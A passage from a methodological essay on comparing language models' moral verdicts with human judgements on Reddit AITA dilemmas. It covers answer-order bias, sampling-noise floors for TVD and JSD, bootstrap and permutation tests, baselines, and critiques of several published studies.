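Each pull can range from −1 to 1. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined word and position pull of −0.91. Its rate of endorsing the same action was 91 percentage points lower when "yes" stood for endorsement than when "no" did, so it must have answered "no" to both questions at least 91% of the time. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. Huang flags the figure because some of the planned answers were unusable. Turning reasoning on reduced the pull by 0.70.

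GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the same test, with a combined pull of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. Reversing a yes-or-no question cannot reveal this pull, because one answer is always affirmative.

The usual remedy is to ask the question both ways and average the results, which cancels the model's bias towards particular answer words and positions. Suppose 70% of a community approves of an action, and a model endorses it 5% of the time when "yes" means approval and 96% of the time when "no" does. The model's TVD from the community is 0.65 with the first wording and 0.26 with the second. Averaging the two gives an endorsement rate of 50.5% and a TVD of 0.195.

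This model answers "no" almost every time, but its average looks like that of an evenly divided model. Averaging can make a bias look like disagreement, which lowers the distance on dilemmas where people are divided. The same can happen with AITA labels if a model favours whichever label comes first and the researcher shuffles the list. Reporting the distribution for each order alongside the average would reveal the bias.

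Free text avoids answer labels. In another of Huang's tests, models stated their decisions in their own words and two other models classified them. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got much worse results from free text, but their prompt contained only the post, while Huang's laid out two courses of action and asked for a decision. Two options are also easier to classify than five verdicts.

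### Refusals and unusable answers

Some answers contain no verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-text condition, 21.0% of replies to the unedited posts gave advice or asked for more information without assigning blame. With the explanation-first prompt, the figure was 0.2%.

A researcher can discard these answers, give them their own label or count them as INFO. Suppose a model answers NTA 54 times in 100, answers YTA 6 times and refuses 40 times. Discarding the refusals gives the earlier 90–10 split and a TVD of 0.35 from the community in the running example. Counting them as INFO gives 0.38, and treating them as a sixth label gives 0.40. A sixth label records what the model did most accurately. INFO is defensible for a reply that asks a question, but not for a refusal on policy grounds, which Huang records separately.

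Unusable answers also affect comparisons between models, because a model may fail on some dilemmas more than others. If Qwen-3-32B's 81 usable scenarios were easier than the other 63, its average distance would be misleadingly low. Dillion and colleagues checked for this by repeating their comparison for each model using only the scenarios where every method had worked, which left 73 for Qwen-3-32B.

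## How sampling noise inflates the distances, and what to compare them with

Suppose a community and a model are each split evenly between NTA and YTA on a dilemma, so the true distance between them is 0. If a researcher collects 32 comments and 32 model answers, the two samples will have equal shares of NTA only about one time in ten. Otherwise, one sample will have more NTAs by chance, and the TVD will be above 0. Averaged over all such pairs of samples, including the equal ones, the TVD will be about 0.10.

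Studies use plug-in estimates, which put the observed shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. A perfect model's true distance is 0, and a distance can't be negative, so every plug-in estimate for that model is either exactly right or too high. Averaging over a thousand dilemmas gives a steadier figure, but it settles near 0.10 rather than 0. The average distance between samples from two identical distributions is called the noise floor. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) point out in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* that JSD has a noise floor too.

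### The floor for TVD

When the two true distributions are the same, the difference between the observed shares of verdict $k$ averages 0 and has a variance of $p_k(1-p_k)(1/n + 1/m)$, where $n$ is the number of human judgements and $m$ the number of model answers. If the difference is roughly normal, its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

$$\text{TVD floor} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\,p_k(1-p_k)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

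If two samples of 32 judgements are drawn from the same even split between two verdicts, the total variation distance between them is 0.10 on average. For two samples of 30 from the five-verdict community in the running example, it is about 0.17. So a model that copied that community perfectly would still appear to be about 0.17 away on average, nearly half the distance of the model that almost always answers NTA.

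The noise floor depends on how divided the community is. With 32 judgements each from the model and the community, it falls from 0.10 for an even split to 0.06 for a 90–10 split, and it is 0 when everyone agrees. A perfect model would therefore seem to do worse on contested dilemmas. Researchers who find that a model matches people less well where people disagree need to check how much of the pattern is noise.

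### The floor for JSD

The floor for JSD comes from a bias in the entropy of samples. A small sample usually misses some of the variety in its source distribution, so its entropy tends to be too low. With $K$ possible outcomes and a large sample of $n$, the shortfall is about $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats, a result that *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) traces to work from the 1950s.

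JSD is the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions, and all three entropies are too low:

1. The human entropy is too low by $(K-1)/(2n)$ and the model entropy by $(K-1)/(2m)$. Their average is too low by $\frac{K-1}{4}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$.
2. The midpoint averages two independent samples, so the variance of each of its shares is a quarter of the sum of the two separate variances. This makes its entropy too low by $\frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$, half as much.
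3. Subtracting an average that is too low raises the result by more than the midpoint's own shortfall lowers it. The difference is the floor:

$$\text{JSD floor} \approx \frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right) \text{ nats}.$$

With five possible verdicts and 30 judgements each from the model and the humans, the average JSD from sampling noise alone is 0.033 nats, or 0.048 bits. If the researcher samples the model only ten times, this average doubles to 0.096 bits. Two studies of a model that matches the human distribution exactly could therefore report JSDs that differ by a factor of two.

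*Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) also gives a formula for samples of different sizes. It agrees with the one above when $n = m$, but for 30 human judgements and ten model answers it gives 0.12 bits, with the same constant. This is apparently because it treats the midpoint as a single pooled sample of 40, in which the larger side counts for more, whereas the usual JSD weights the two sides equally. Under the pooled formula, increasing one sample beyond about 2.4 times the size of the other raises the bias, whereas with an equal-weight midpoint extra samples always reduce it.

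### When the formulas hold

Both formulas assume that every judgement is an independent draw. AITA comments probably aren't fully independent, so 30 of them carry less information than 30 independent ones and the real floor is higher.

The JSD formula also assumes that no verdict is very rare. It adds the same amount to its estimate of the floor for every verdict on the list, but a verdict that one person in a thousand gives will almost never appear in a sample of 30 and adds almost nothing to the actual floor. Moderately rare verdicts are less of a problem. In the running example, the community gives INFO 2% of the time, and the floor for 30 judgements a side, calculated directly, is about 0.052 bits, close to the formula's 0.048.

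Gerlach and colleagues found that the bias shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ for word frequencies, where the number of rare categories is unlimited. That would matter to a researcher comparing the reasons people give for their verdicts, which can also vary without limit, but not to one comparing five labels.

### Why subtracting the floor doesn't always work

It is tempting to subtract the floor from every reported distance. For JSD this is roughly right. For TVD it is not, as a community with an even split and 32 judgements a side shows:

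| Model's true split | True TVD | Average plug-in TVD | True JSD (bits) | Average plug-in JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 55–45 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 60–40 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 70–30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| 90–10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.147 | 0.16 |

Sampling noise inflates JSD by about 0.01 bits throughout. It stops inflating TVD once the true gap is large compared with the noise, because chance then pushes the observed gap up about as often as down. Subtracting 0.10 from the TVD in the last row would turn a correct 0.40 into 0.30.

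Noise therefore distorts comparisons between good models the most. The model with a 55–45 split and the one that matches the community exactly have almost the same TVD (0.11 and 0.10), even though only the first has a real error.

JSD's floor also falls faster as the samples grow. Doubling both samples halves it, while halving the TVD floor takes four times as many judgements. This does not make JSD better at detecting small differences, because JSD also shrinks faster than TVD as the true difference gets smaller. Halving a small TVD cuts the JSD to about a quarter.

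### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the sampling on a computer. DeDeo and colleagues recommend it for JSD when there are at least as many observations as categories. For one dilemma, the steps are:

1. Compute the plug-in distance from the observed verdicts.
2. Draw $n$ verdicts at random from the human ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and draw $m$ from the model's answers in the same way.
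3. Compute the distance between these two new samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more and average the results.
5. Subtract the plug-in distance from that average. The difference estimates how much sampling inflates the distance, so subtract it from the plug-in distance as well.

In the running example, suppose the shares come from 100 comments and 100 answers. The plug-in JSD is 0.155 bits and the resampled values average about 0.159, so the estimated inflation is 0.004 and the corrected JSD is 0.151.

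A corrected JSD can fall below 0, the lowest value a true JSD can take. Negative values should stay in the average because they offset the values that chance pushed too high on other dilemmas. Setting them to 0 would bring back part of the bias.

The correction is less effective for TVD. For two identical even splits and 32 judgements a side, it lowers the average only from 0.10 to about 0.06. The resampling starts from shares that already differ by chance, and at that gap the inflation is smaller than at a true gap of 0. (For KL divergence the bootstrap fails completely. DeDeo and colleagues note that a resample can happen to leave out a category on one side, which makes the result infinite.)

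### Intervals

The bootstrap can also show how uncertain a study's average distance is. The researcher draws as many dilemmas as the study has, with replacement, and averages their distances. After repeating this many times, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This interval shows how much the average could vary with the choice of dilemmas. It does not correct for the inflation from sampling noise, because every resampled average is inflated too.

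To compare two models, the researcher scores both on the same resampled dilemmas and records the difference for each resample. Some dilemmas are hard for every model, and this pairing keeps that shared difficulty from widening the interval around the difference. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for its accuracy scores. On one test with the fine-grained labels, GPT-5 led the open model gpt-oss-120B by 0.015, but the 95% interval ran from −0.029 to 0.059, so the data are compatible with a lead for either model.

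An interval around a TVD is a poor test of whether the true distance is 0. Plug-in distances are almost never exactly 0, so the interval will usually exclude 0 even for a perfect model.

### A permutation test

A permutation test is designed for that question. If the model and the community really had the same distribution, it would make no difference which verdicts came from which side. So the researcher mixes them up:

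1. Compute the distance between the observed samples.
2. Put all $n + m$ verdicts on the dilemma into one pile, shuffle it, and deal out $n$ as "human" and $m$ as "model".
3. Compute the distance between the two dealt samples, and repeat many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the observed one. That proportion is the p-value.

Suppose that seven of ten commenters say NTA and three say YTA, while a model answers NTA all ten times. The TVD is 0.30. To test whether chance could explain this gap, we pool the twenty verdicts, which gives 17 NTAs and three YTAs, and shuffle them into two groups of ten. If all three YTAs fall in the same group, the shuffled TVD is 0.30, and otherwise it is 0.10. They fall in the same group 21% of the time, so the p-value is 0.21, and these verdicts are weak evidence that the model and the community differ.

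The average of the shuffled distances, here 0.14, also estimates the noise floor, without a formula or any assumption about rare verdicts. For a whole study, the researcher shuffles within each dilemma, averages over the dilemmas, and compares the real average with the shuffled ones. This can reveal differences too small to detect in any single dilemma.

Lourie and colleagues used a permutation test for another purpose in *Scruples*, to find verbs that appear more often in actions that people judged less ethical. Some of their p-values came out as exactly zero because none of 100,000 shuffles matched the real figure, although the true p-values could not be zero. A permutation test on distances can produce the same error, and adding one to both the number of matching shuffles and the total number of shuffles prevents it. Lourie and colleagues also corrected for testing many verbs at once.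 Testing many dilemmas separately calls for a similar correction, because a researcher who tests 1,000 at the 5% level should expect up to about 50 false alarms from a perfect model.

The test also relies on independent judgements. If commenters copy each other, it will find differences that come from the copying.

### More model samples

Sampling the model more often is the simplest remedy, but it helps only up to a point. The table gives the JSD floor in bits for five verdicts.

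| Human judgements | 10 model answers | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 400 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

With 30 human judgements, increasing the number of model answers from 30 to 1,000 removes about half of the noise floor. The rest comes from sampling noise in the human judgements, which neither more model answers nor reading the model's token probabilities can reduce.

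The human sample usually limits precision more than the model sample does. If a two-verdict dilemma divides people evenly and has eight comments, the median in *Scruples*, the TVD floor is about 0.20 with eight model answers and still 0.14 with an unlimited number. Researchers can't collect more comments from an old Reddit thread. Keeping only posts with many comments lowers the floor, but posts that attract hundreds of comments may not be typical of the forum.

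### Guessing baselines

Even a distance free of noise needs a baseline. A uniform guesser, which gives every verdict equal probability, is the easiest to compute but often too easy to beat. With two verdicts, its TVD from the community is the consensus minus one half, so the distance is small on divided dilemmas even though the guesser uses no information about them.

A predictor that returns the forum's overall shares for every dilemma is a stricter test than a uniform guesser, and the choice between the two can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues scored models by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Their best model scored 1.027 nats on the development set, and they estimated that the best attainable score was 0.735. They list their "Prior" baseline, which predicts each verdict's overall probability, at 1.609, the same score as a uniform guesser. According to a note, calibration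 flattened any baseline that did worse than uniform. But the overall shares should do much better than uniform, scoring about 1.13 if the average shares per post are close to the shares over all judgements.

The best model had covered two-thirds of the distance from 1.609 to the best attainable score, and about a quarter of the distance from 1.13. The second fraction better indicates how much the model had learned about individual posts.

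### The majority copier

A baseline that always gives the community's most common verdict has a TVD of one minus the consensus. With two verdicts, this is lower than the uniform guesser's TVD only when consensus is above 0.75. A study's average for either baseline therefore depends on how many contested dilemmas it includes. Reporting the baselines separately for each level of consensus avoids this problem.

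Unlike the guessers, the copier needs the correct majority answer for every dilemma. A model that only matches the copier's score may be able to predict which side most people take, but that score is no evidence that it can predict how many disagree.

When there are few human judgements, a model that always gives the majority verdict can score better than one that gives the true distribution. Suppose that 90% of a large community would say NTA, but only three people comment. A model that gives the true 90–10 split has an average TVD of 0.15 from the three observed verdicts, while a model that always answers NTA has an average of 0.10. All three commenters say NTA 73% of the time, and the one-sided answer then matches them exactly. For this community, the advantage lasts up to six comments. A study with three judgements per dilemma can therefore reward a model for ignoring the minority. With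 cross-entropy, the true distribution always gets the best score on average, but the score becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a verdict that someone chose, whereas TVD stays finite.

### Split halves

A common way to estimate how close a model can be expected to get to human judgements is to split the judgements on each dilemma randomly into two halves and measure the distance between the halves. Averaging over several random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

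Both halves come from the same community, so the true distance between them is 0 and any distance measured between them is sampling noise. This noise shrinks as more people judge the dilemma, however deeply they disagree, so it does not measure human disagreement.

Half-samples are also noisier than full ones. Splitting 30 human judgements gives two samples of 15, and with five possible verdicts, the JSD floor between them is 0.096 bits. Comparing all 30 judgements with 30 model answers lowers the floor to 0.048 bits. A perfect model would therefore seem twice as close to people as people are to each other, and a mediocre model could seem to agree with people as well as they agree with each other.

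The fair comparison uses equal sample sizes. It measures the distance from one half of the comments to the other half, then from the first half to the same number of model answers, 15. If the second distance is larger on average, the model is further from the community than a new group of its members would be.

### The BEST estimate

Lourie and colleagues took a different route. They imagine an oracle that knows the true probability of every verdict on a post but not which verdicts people happened to give. Even the oracle would not score perfectly against the observed judgements. BEST, short for "Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus", estimates the score that it would get:

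1. Use all the posts together to estimate how true distributions vary from post to post. The method assumes that they follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of shares, and fits its parameters $\alpha$ to the counts.
2. For each post, combine this with the observed counts $Y$. The plausible true distributions then follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha + Y$.
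3. Draw one plausible distribution for each post, treat it as the oracle's prediction, and score it against the observed judgements.
4. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

The post about the salesperson had seven judgements, all in the poster's favour (NTA). If we keep only two verdicts and assume, for simplicity, that every split was equally likely before anyone commented, the estimated true NTA share is about 0.89 rather than 1, because a few people who disagree could easily have been missing from the sample. The oracle's expected TVD on this post is 0.11, so a model that scored 0.11 would have little room for improvement.

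The procedure works with most measures, including TVD and JSD. In simulations, Lourie and colleagues found that its estimate of the oracle's cross-entropy was within about 1% of the true value, even with only three judgements per example or when the true distributions didn't fit the Dirichlet assumption. They did not report simulations for TVD or JSD. BEST also assumes that judgements are independent and that the number of judgements on a post is unrelated to the verdicts. The second assumption is doubtful on Reddit, where controversial posts may attract more comments.

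BEST has an advantage over measuring human performance because a person usually gives one verdict rather than predicting everyone's. On *Scruples* posts, people scored 0.468 on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, while the attainable score estimated with BEST was 0.682. Using the human score as the ceiling would have understated how much models could improve.

The oracle's probabilities are exact, so its score contains no sampling noise. This makes the target slightly too strict for a model that gives 30 answers per dilemma. Drawing 30 simulated answers from each plausible distribution in step 3 and scoring those instead would correct this.

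### A worked case: German parliamentary debates

The study of German parliamentary debates reports several of these reference points. Its annotators and models labelled passages by the kind of solidarity or anti-solidarity the speaker expressed towards migrants. With the ten fine-grained labels, the mean TVD from the humans was 0.49 for an ensemble of three models with one vote each. The mean TVD was 0.45 between random groups of annotators and 0.75 for a random baseline.

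The random baseline shuffles the models' real answers among the passages, which keeps the overall share of each label but breaks the link between answer and text. It therefore plays much the same role as a predictor that uses overall shares, rather than one that guesses uniformly.

By these figures, the ensemble closed 87% of the gap between the baseline and the human comparison (0.26 out of 0.30). With the four broad labels, it closed only 68%. The paper concludes that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement.

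The small number of annotators weakens that conclusion. Each passage had at least three annotations, and no more than five assistants worked on either batch of passages. When a group of three to five is split in two, the smaller side has one or two people, whereas the ensemble's distance is measured between three votes and the full group. On a passage where annotators are evenly divided between two labels, one person and two others would be 0.50 apart on average, while two groups of three would be 0.31 apart. An ensemble that behaved exactly like three more annotators should therefore have scored below 0.45. The actual ensemble scored more than 0.04 above what such an ensemble would have, though the published averages don't show how much more.

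The number of votes also helps explain why the ensemble beats every single model. A single model puts all its probability on one label, so its TVD from a group is the share of the group that chose another label. GPT-5's TVD of 0.57 on the ten labels means that it disagreed with the average annotator 57% of the time. On an evenly divided passage, even a perfect imitator of the annotators would be 0.50 from them on average if it gave one answer, and 0.31 from a group of three annotators if it gave three answers. Some of the ensemble's improvement would therefore have appeared even if it understood the texts no better than a single model.

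### Averaging per dilemma or pooling first

When each dilemma has only a few judgements, pooling them across dilemmas before computing the distance reduces sampling noise. For example, a thousand dilemmas with eight comments each give 8,000 human judgements. With the same number of model answers and two evenly split verdicts, pooling lowers the TVD floor from about 0.20 to less than 0.01.

But pooling lets opposite errors cancel. If people split 0.9 NTA to 0.1 YTA on one dilemma and 0.1 to 0.9 on another, and a model gives the reverse split on each, the mean TVD is 0.8 and the pooled TVD is 0. The pooled TVD measures whether the model gives each verdict as often as people do overall, not whether it matches verdicts to the right dilemmas. Shuffling a model's answers among dilemmas, as in the German study's baseline, would therefore leave it unchanged. If every dilemma counts equally, the pooled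 TVD cannot exceed the mean TVD.

The German study contains a real case of such cancellation. On 975 passages from 1990 onwards by speakers from six parties, Llama-3.3-70B's overall share of anti-solidarity labels was only about 2 percentage points below the human share. But its share was 12.4 points too low for the centre-right CDU/CSU and 14.7 points too high for the left-wing Die Linke. In nearly all of the false anti-solidarity labels for Die Linke that the researchers checked, the model had attributed to the speaker a hostile view of migrants that the speaker was criticising.

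Pooling within groups of similar dilemmas, as in the breakdown by party, is a reasonable compromise when each dilemma has too few judgements. It reduces the noise and still reveals errors that differ between groups, though errors inside a group can cancel. Researchers who pool AITA comments also need to average the posts' shares rather than add up the raw counts. Some posts in *Scruples* have thousands more judgements than others, so a handful of popular threads would otherwise determine the result.

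## What studies of moral judgement have measured

Only a few studies have measured TVD or JSD between people's moral verdicts and a model's. Others publish related figures, such as the overall share of each verdict, from which readers can sometimes calculate a distance or at least a lower bound.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues ran the most direct test. They collected 22,451 AITA posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, and kept only the NTA and YTA verdicts. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's jargon and framing, because models may have been trained on AITA threads and tend to side with the narrator. They also asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each rewritten text still resembled an AITA post, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged.

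The result, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma on average. (The paper's figure of 42 replies per dilemma does not fit its own totals, which give about 30 for the full collection.)

Each model read a rewritten dilemma, called the main actor's behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and then explained why. It did this once for every human judgement of that dilemma. The distance is the TVD between the model and human distributions over the two verdicts.

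Rewriting seems to have removed most of the bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, the KL divergence between models and commenters was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator and over 0.35 when more than 90% opposed the narrator. After rewriting, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

Rewriting the posts also meant that the commenters and the models judged different texts. Russo and colleagues tested whether rewriting preserved the story by asking 100 people multiple-choice questions, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. Readers of the new versions chose the most common answer among readers of the originals 86–92% of the time. But no people judged the rewritten dilemmas, so it is unknown whether human verdicts would have stayed the same. The published examples are all in the third person, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling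 AITA posts in the third person changed 27.3% of models' verdicts. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from the rewriting.

The overall verdict shares reported by Russo and colleagues contain an error. Their preprint gives 63% NTA and 27% YTA, while the published version gives 27% NTA and 63% YTA. Neither pair adds up to 100%, although the dataset has only these two verdicts. The preprint's order is more plausible, since NTA is the most common verdict in other counts of AITA. The missing 10% may be the ESH, NAH and INFO verdicts that Russo and colleagues dropped, but they report that these made up only 1.4% of comments.

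### The distances

These are the mean TVDs in the published version:

| Source of the answers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of all ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas, inferred traits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas, self-reported traits | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
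| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The text of both versions gives 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for Claude. The table's figures are slightly lower for the GPT models and higher for Claude, with no Claude model below 0.29. It is also unclear whether "o1" is the full model, because one of the paper's charts labels it "O1-mini".

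The council picks a model at random for each answer, so its distribution is a mixture of the ten models' distributions. It scored 0.22, well below the models' average of 0.29. Two versions that used personas did worse than the plain GPT models. One gave the model an age and gender drawn from what commenters had disclosed, and the other gave it scores for age, gender and political leaning, inferred from the other forums where commenters posted.

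At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its TVD is the share of commenters who chose the other verdict. Rescaling 63% and 27% to sum to one gives a 70–30 split. A program that always gave the more common verdict, without reading anything, would therefore score 0.30. Only o1 and the council do better at this temperature, by 0.01.

### Comparison with simple baselines

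Russo and colleagues sort the dilemmas into five levels of consensus. The table below shows the scores three simple predictors would get at each level, with 32 human judgements and 32 predictor answers per dilemma. The perfect imitator's score is the noise floor, and the coin is the uniform guesser.

| Consensus | Perfect imitator | Majority copier | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
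| 0.6–0.7 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

(In the first row, the coin beats the perfect imitator because that level contains only dilemmas whose observed split was close to even.)

The best single model scores 0.23, only slightly better than the coin or the copier, and most of the models are worse than both. If the dilemmas with a YTA majority are as lopsided as those with an NTA majority, a predictor that gave the overall 70–30 split on every dilemma would score roughly 0.17, better than the council and every model in the study.

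These baselines depend on the labels of the consensus levels being accurate, which they may not be. The five levels contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas, the most even split possible of 1,618. Bands of fixed width would almost never divide a dataset this evenly by chance. Either Russo and colleagues balanced the dataset deliberately, or the levels are fifths of the dataset and their labels are approximate.

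The main finding is that models match people well when consensus is high and less well as it falls. Near an even split, the mean TVD reaches about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. Noise cannot explain gaps this large, because even a perfect imitator would score only about 0.10. If people split 55–45 on a dilemma, a TVD of 0.34 means that the model splits either 89–11 for the majority's verdict or 79–21 for the minority's.

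The majority copier, which always identifies the majority view correctly and repeats it, shows the same pattern more strongly, rising from 0.05 to 0.45. Models could therefore show this decline without misunderstanding contested dilemmas. According to the preprint, the verdict that models fell back on was usually "acceptable", but the published version omits this.

### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues also tried to reduce the distance. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling (DMP), gives the model a different set of moral priorities each time it answers. DMP relies on 60 values, such as autonomy, care and honesty, that they compiled from the reasons people and models gave for their verdicts. Models drew on a narrower range of these values than people did.

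1. **Count the values.** Work out how often each of the 60 values appears in the reasons that people gave. These shares are the base distribution, $G_0$.
2. **Adjust for the topic.** For each topic, such as family or work, form a distribution $G_t$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha G_0$. A large $\alpha$ keeps the topic close to the base distribution, and a small one lets it vary widely. The main results use $\alpha = 10$.
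3. **Draw profiles.** For a dilemma with 32 human judgements, draw 32 value profiles from its topic's distribution. A profile might contain three values, with weights that sum to one.
4. **Ask for verdicts.** Give the model one profile at a time and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by those values.
5. **Compare.** Turn the 32 verdicts into shares and compute the TVD from the human distribution as before.

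The profiles don't include how people judged the dilemma. A model could also ignore the profiles, keep its original verdict and cite the new values in its explanation.

With DMP, the mean TVD fell from the council's 0.22 to 0.08. The reported 64.3% improvement is this reduction as a percentage of the council's distance, not a share of dilemmas (the rounded figures give 63.6%). The paper's introduction describes the improvement as better alignment with human values, but it concerns verdicts. Overlap, which is one minus TVD, rose from 78% to 92%, a relative increase of 18%.

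Russo and colleagues then collected 300 new dilemmas that they had not used to build the list of values. On these, the TVD fell from 0.24 to 0.11, a reduction of 54.2%. This is probably the better guide to how the method would do elsewhere, because the main result depends heavily on the choice of $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Mean TVD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.116 |
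| 50 | 0.142 |

Russo and colleagues compared the settings on the same dilemmas that produced the headline figure, and the best setting did much better than its neighbours. Even $\alpha = 1$, which lets the topic distributions differ widely from the values people cite, does better than the council, so part of the benefit may come simply from varying the prompt. But variety alone is not enough, since profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what moral judgements rest on, brought no improvement.

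Some of the results also look too good. The mean of 0.08 is what a model that imitated the community perfectly would score with 32 answers per dilemma. Russo and colleagues report a fall from 0.31 to 0.05 for the dilemmas with the lowest consensus, but a model whose probabilities exactly matched the observed human shares would still average about 0.07, because its 32 answers would vary by chance. It would need at least 63 answers per dilemma to reach 0.05.

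One possible explanation is that the figures combine several runs. Russo and colleagues repeated the comparison of $\alpha$ values ten times. If they averaged the model's shares over the runs before taking the difference, this would have removed most of the noise in its answers, and a method that split evenly on the most divided dilemmas would then score about 0.05. Alternatively, positive and negative differences may have cancelled before the researchers took the absolute value. Either procedure would make the comparison with the council unfair unless they treated the council's answers the same way.

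A lower TVD over 32 answers does not help someone who reads only one, so Russo and colleagues tested a variant that merges several profiles into a single reply. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with a standard reply and a merged one. People rated the merged replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The paper gives a p-value of 0.032 for this preference. But with 500 comparisons, a result at least this far from 50% would occur by chance about half the time, so it is no real evidence of a preference.

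### JSD and tied judgements

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) used JSD on questions chosen because people disagree about them. Its moral dilemmas were 100 AITA posts from *Scruples* and 43 short stories, each with yes-or-no answers from 25 people. It included a story only if no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B.

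The models did not simply give a verdict. One copy of a model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy judged the arguments in one of two ways:

- A pairwise judge saw both arguments together and chose the better one or declared a tie.
- A pointwise judge scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and the side with the higher score won. Equal scores were a tie.

Each judge did this three times. A side scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its average over the three rounds became its probability.

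Pairwise judging produced a higher JSD from the human answers than pointwise judging, both on moral dilemmas and on the two other types of question with human data. The JSD values appear only in charts, so readers can only estimate them.

The conversion to probabilities makes this result hard to interpret. A judge that declares three ties gets the distribution 50–50, exactly as if it had chosen each side half the time. Against a community that splits evenly, its JSD is 0. A judge that picked a side at random each time would match that community's true distribution just as well, but with only three rounds its JSD would average about 0.09 bits. The method therefore rewards ties, and pointwise judges tied more often on the AITA posts:

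| Model | Calls the dilemma debatable when asked directly | Pairwise ties | Pointwise ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 26% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 11% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 1% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 1% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 27% | 40% |

A tie may not be a moral judgement. The judges were told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and Radharapu and colleagues note that models often declared a tie when both arguments were well written. A judge with a firm view about who was at fault can still give two equally good arguments the same score.

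Claude 3.5 Haiku called 79% of the AITA dilemmas debatable when given that option, but as a pairwise judge it preferred one side on 74% of them. A study that used only one of these tasks could conclude that the model avoids taking sides or that it takes them too readily, depending on the task.

### Distances from overall verdict shares

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 AITA posts and let them choose from all five verdicts. They compared the models' overall verdict shares with those of the forum's official verdicts. They don't report a TVD, but most of the pooled distances can be calculated directly from the published shares.

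| Source | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO | Pooled TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4% | 17% | ~2% | ~2% | ~2% | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 6%? | 5%? | 0% | about 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | – | – | – | 0.11–0.13 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | – | – | – | 0.12–0.14 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | 0% | 24.4% | 0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 0.23 |
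| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | 15.1% | 5.1% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 39.4% | 35.5% | 11.3% | 0.80 |

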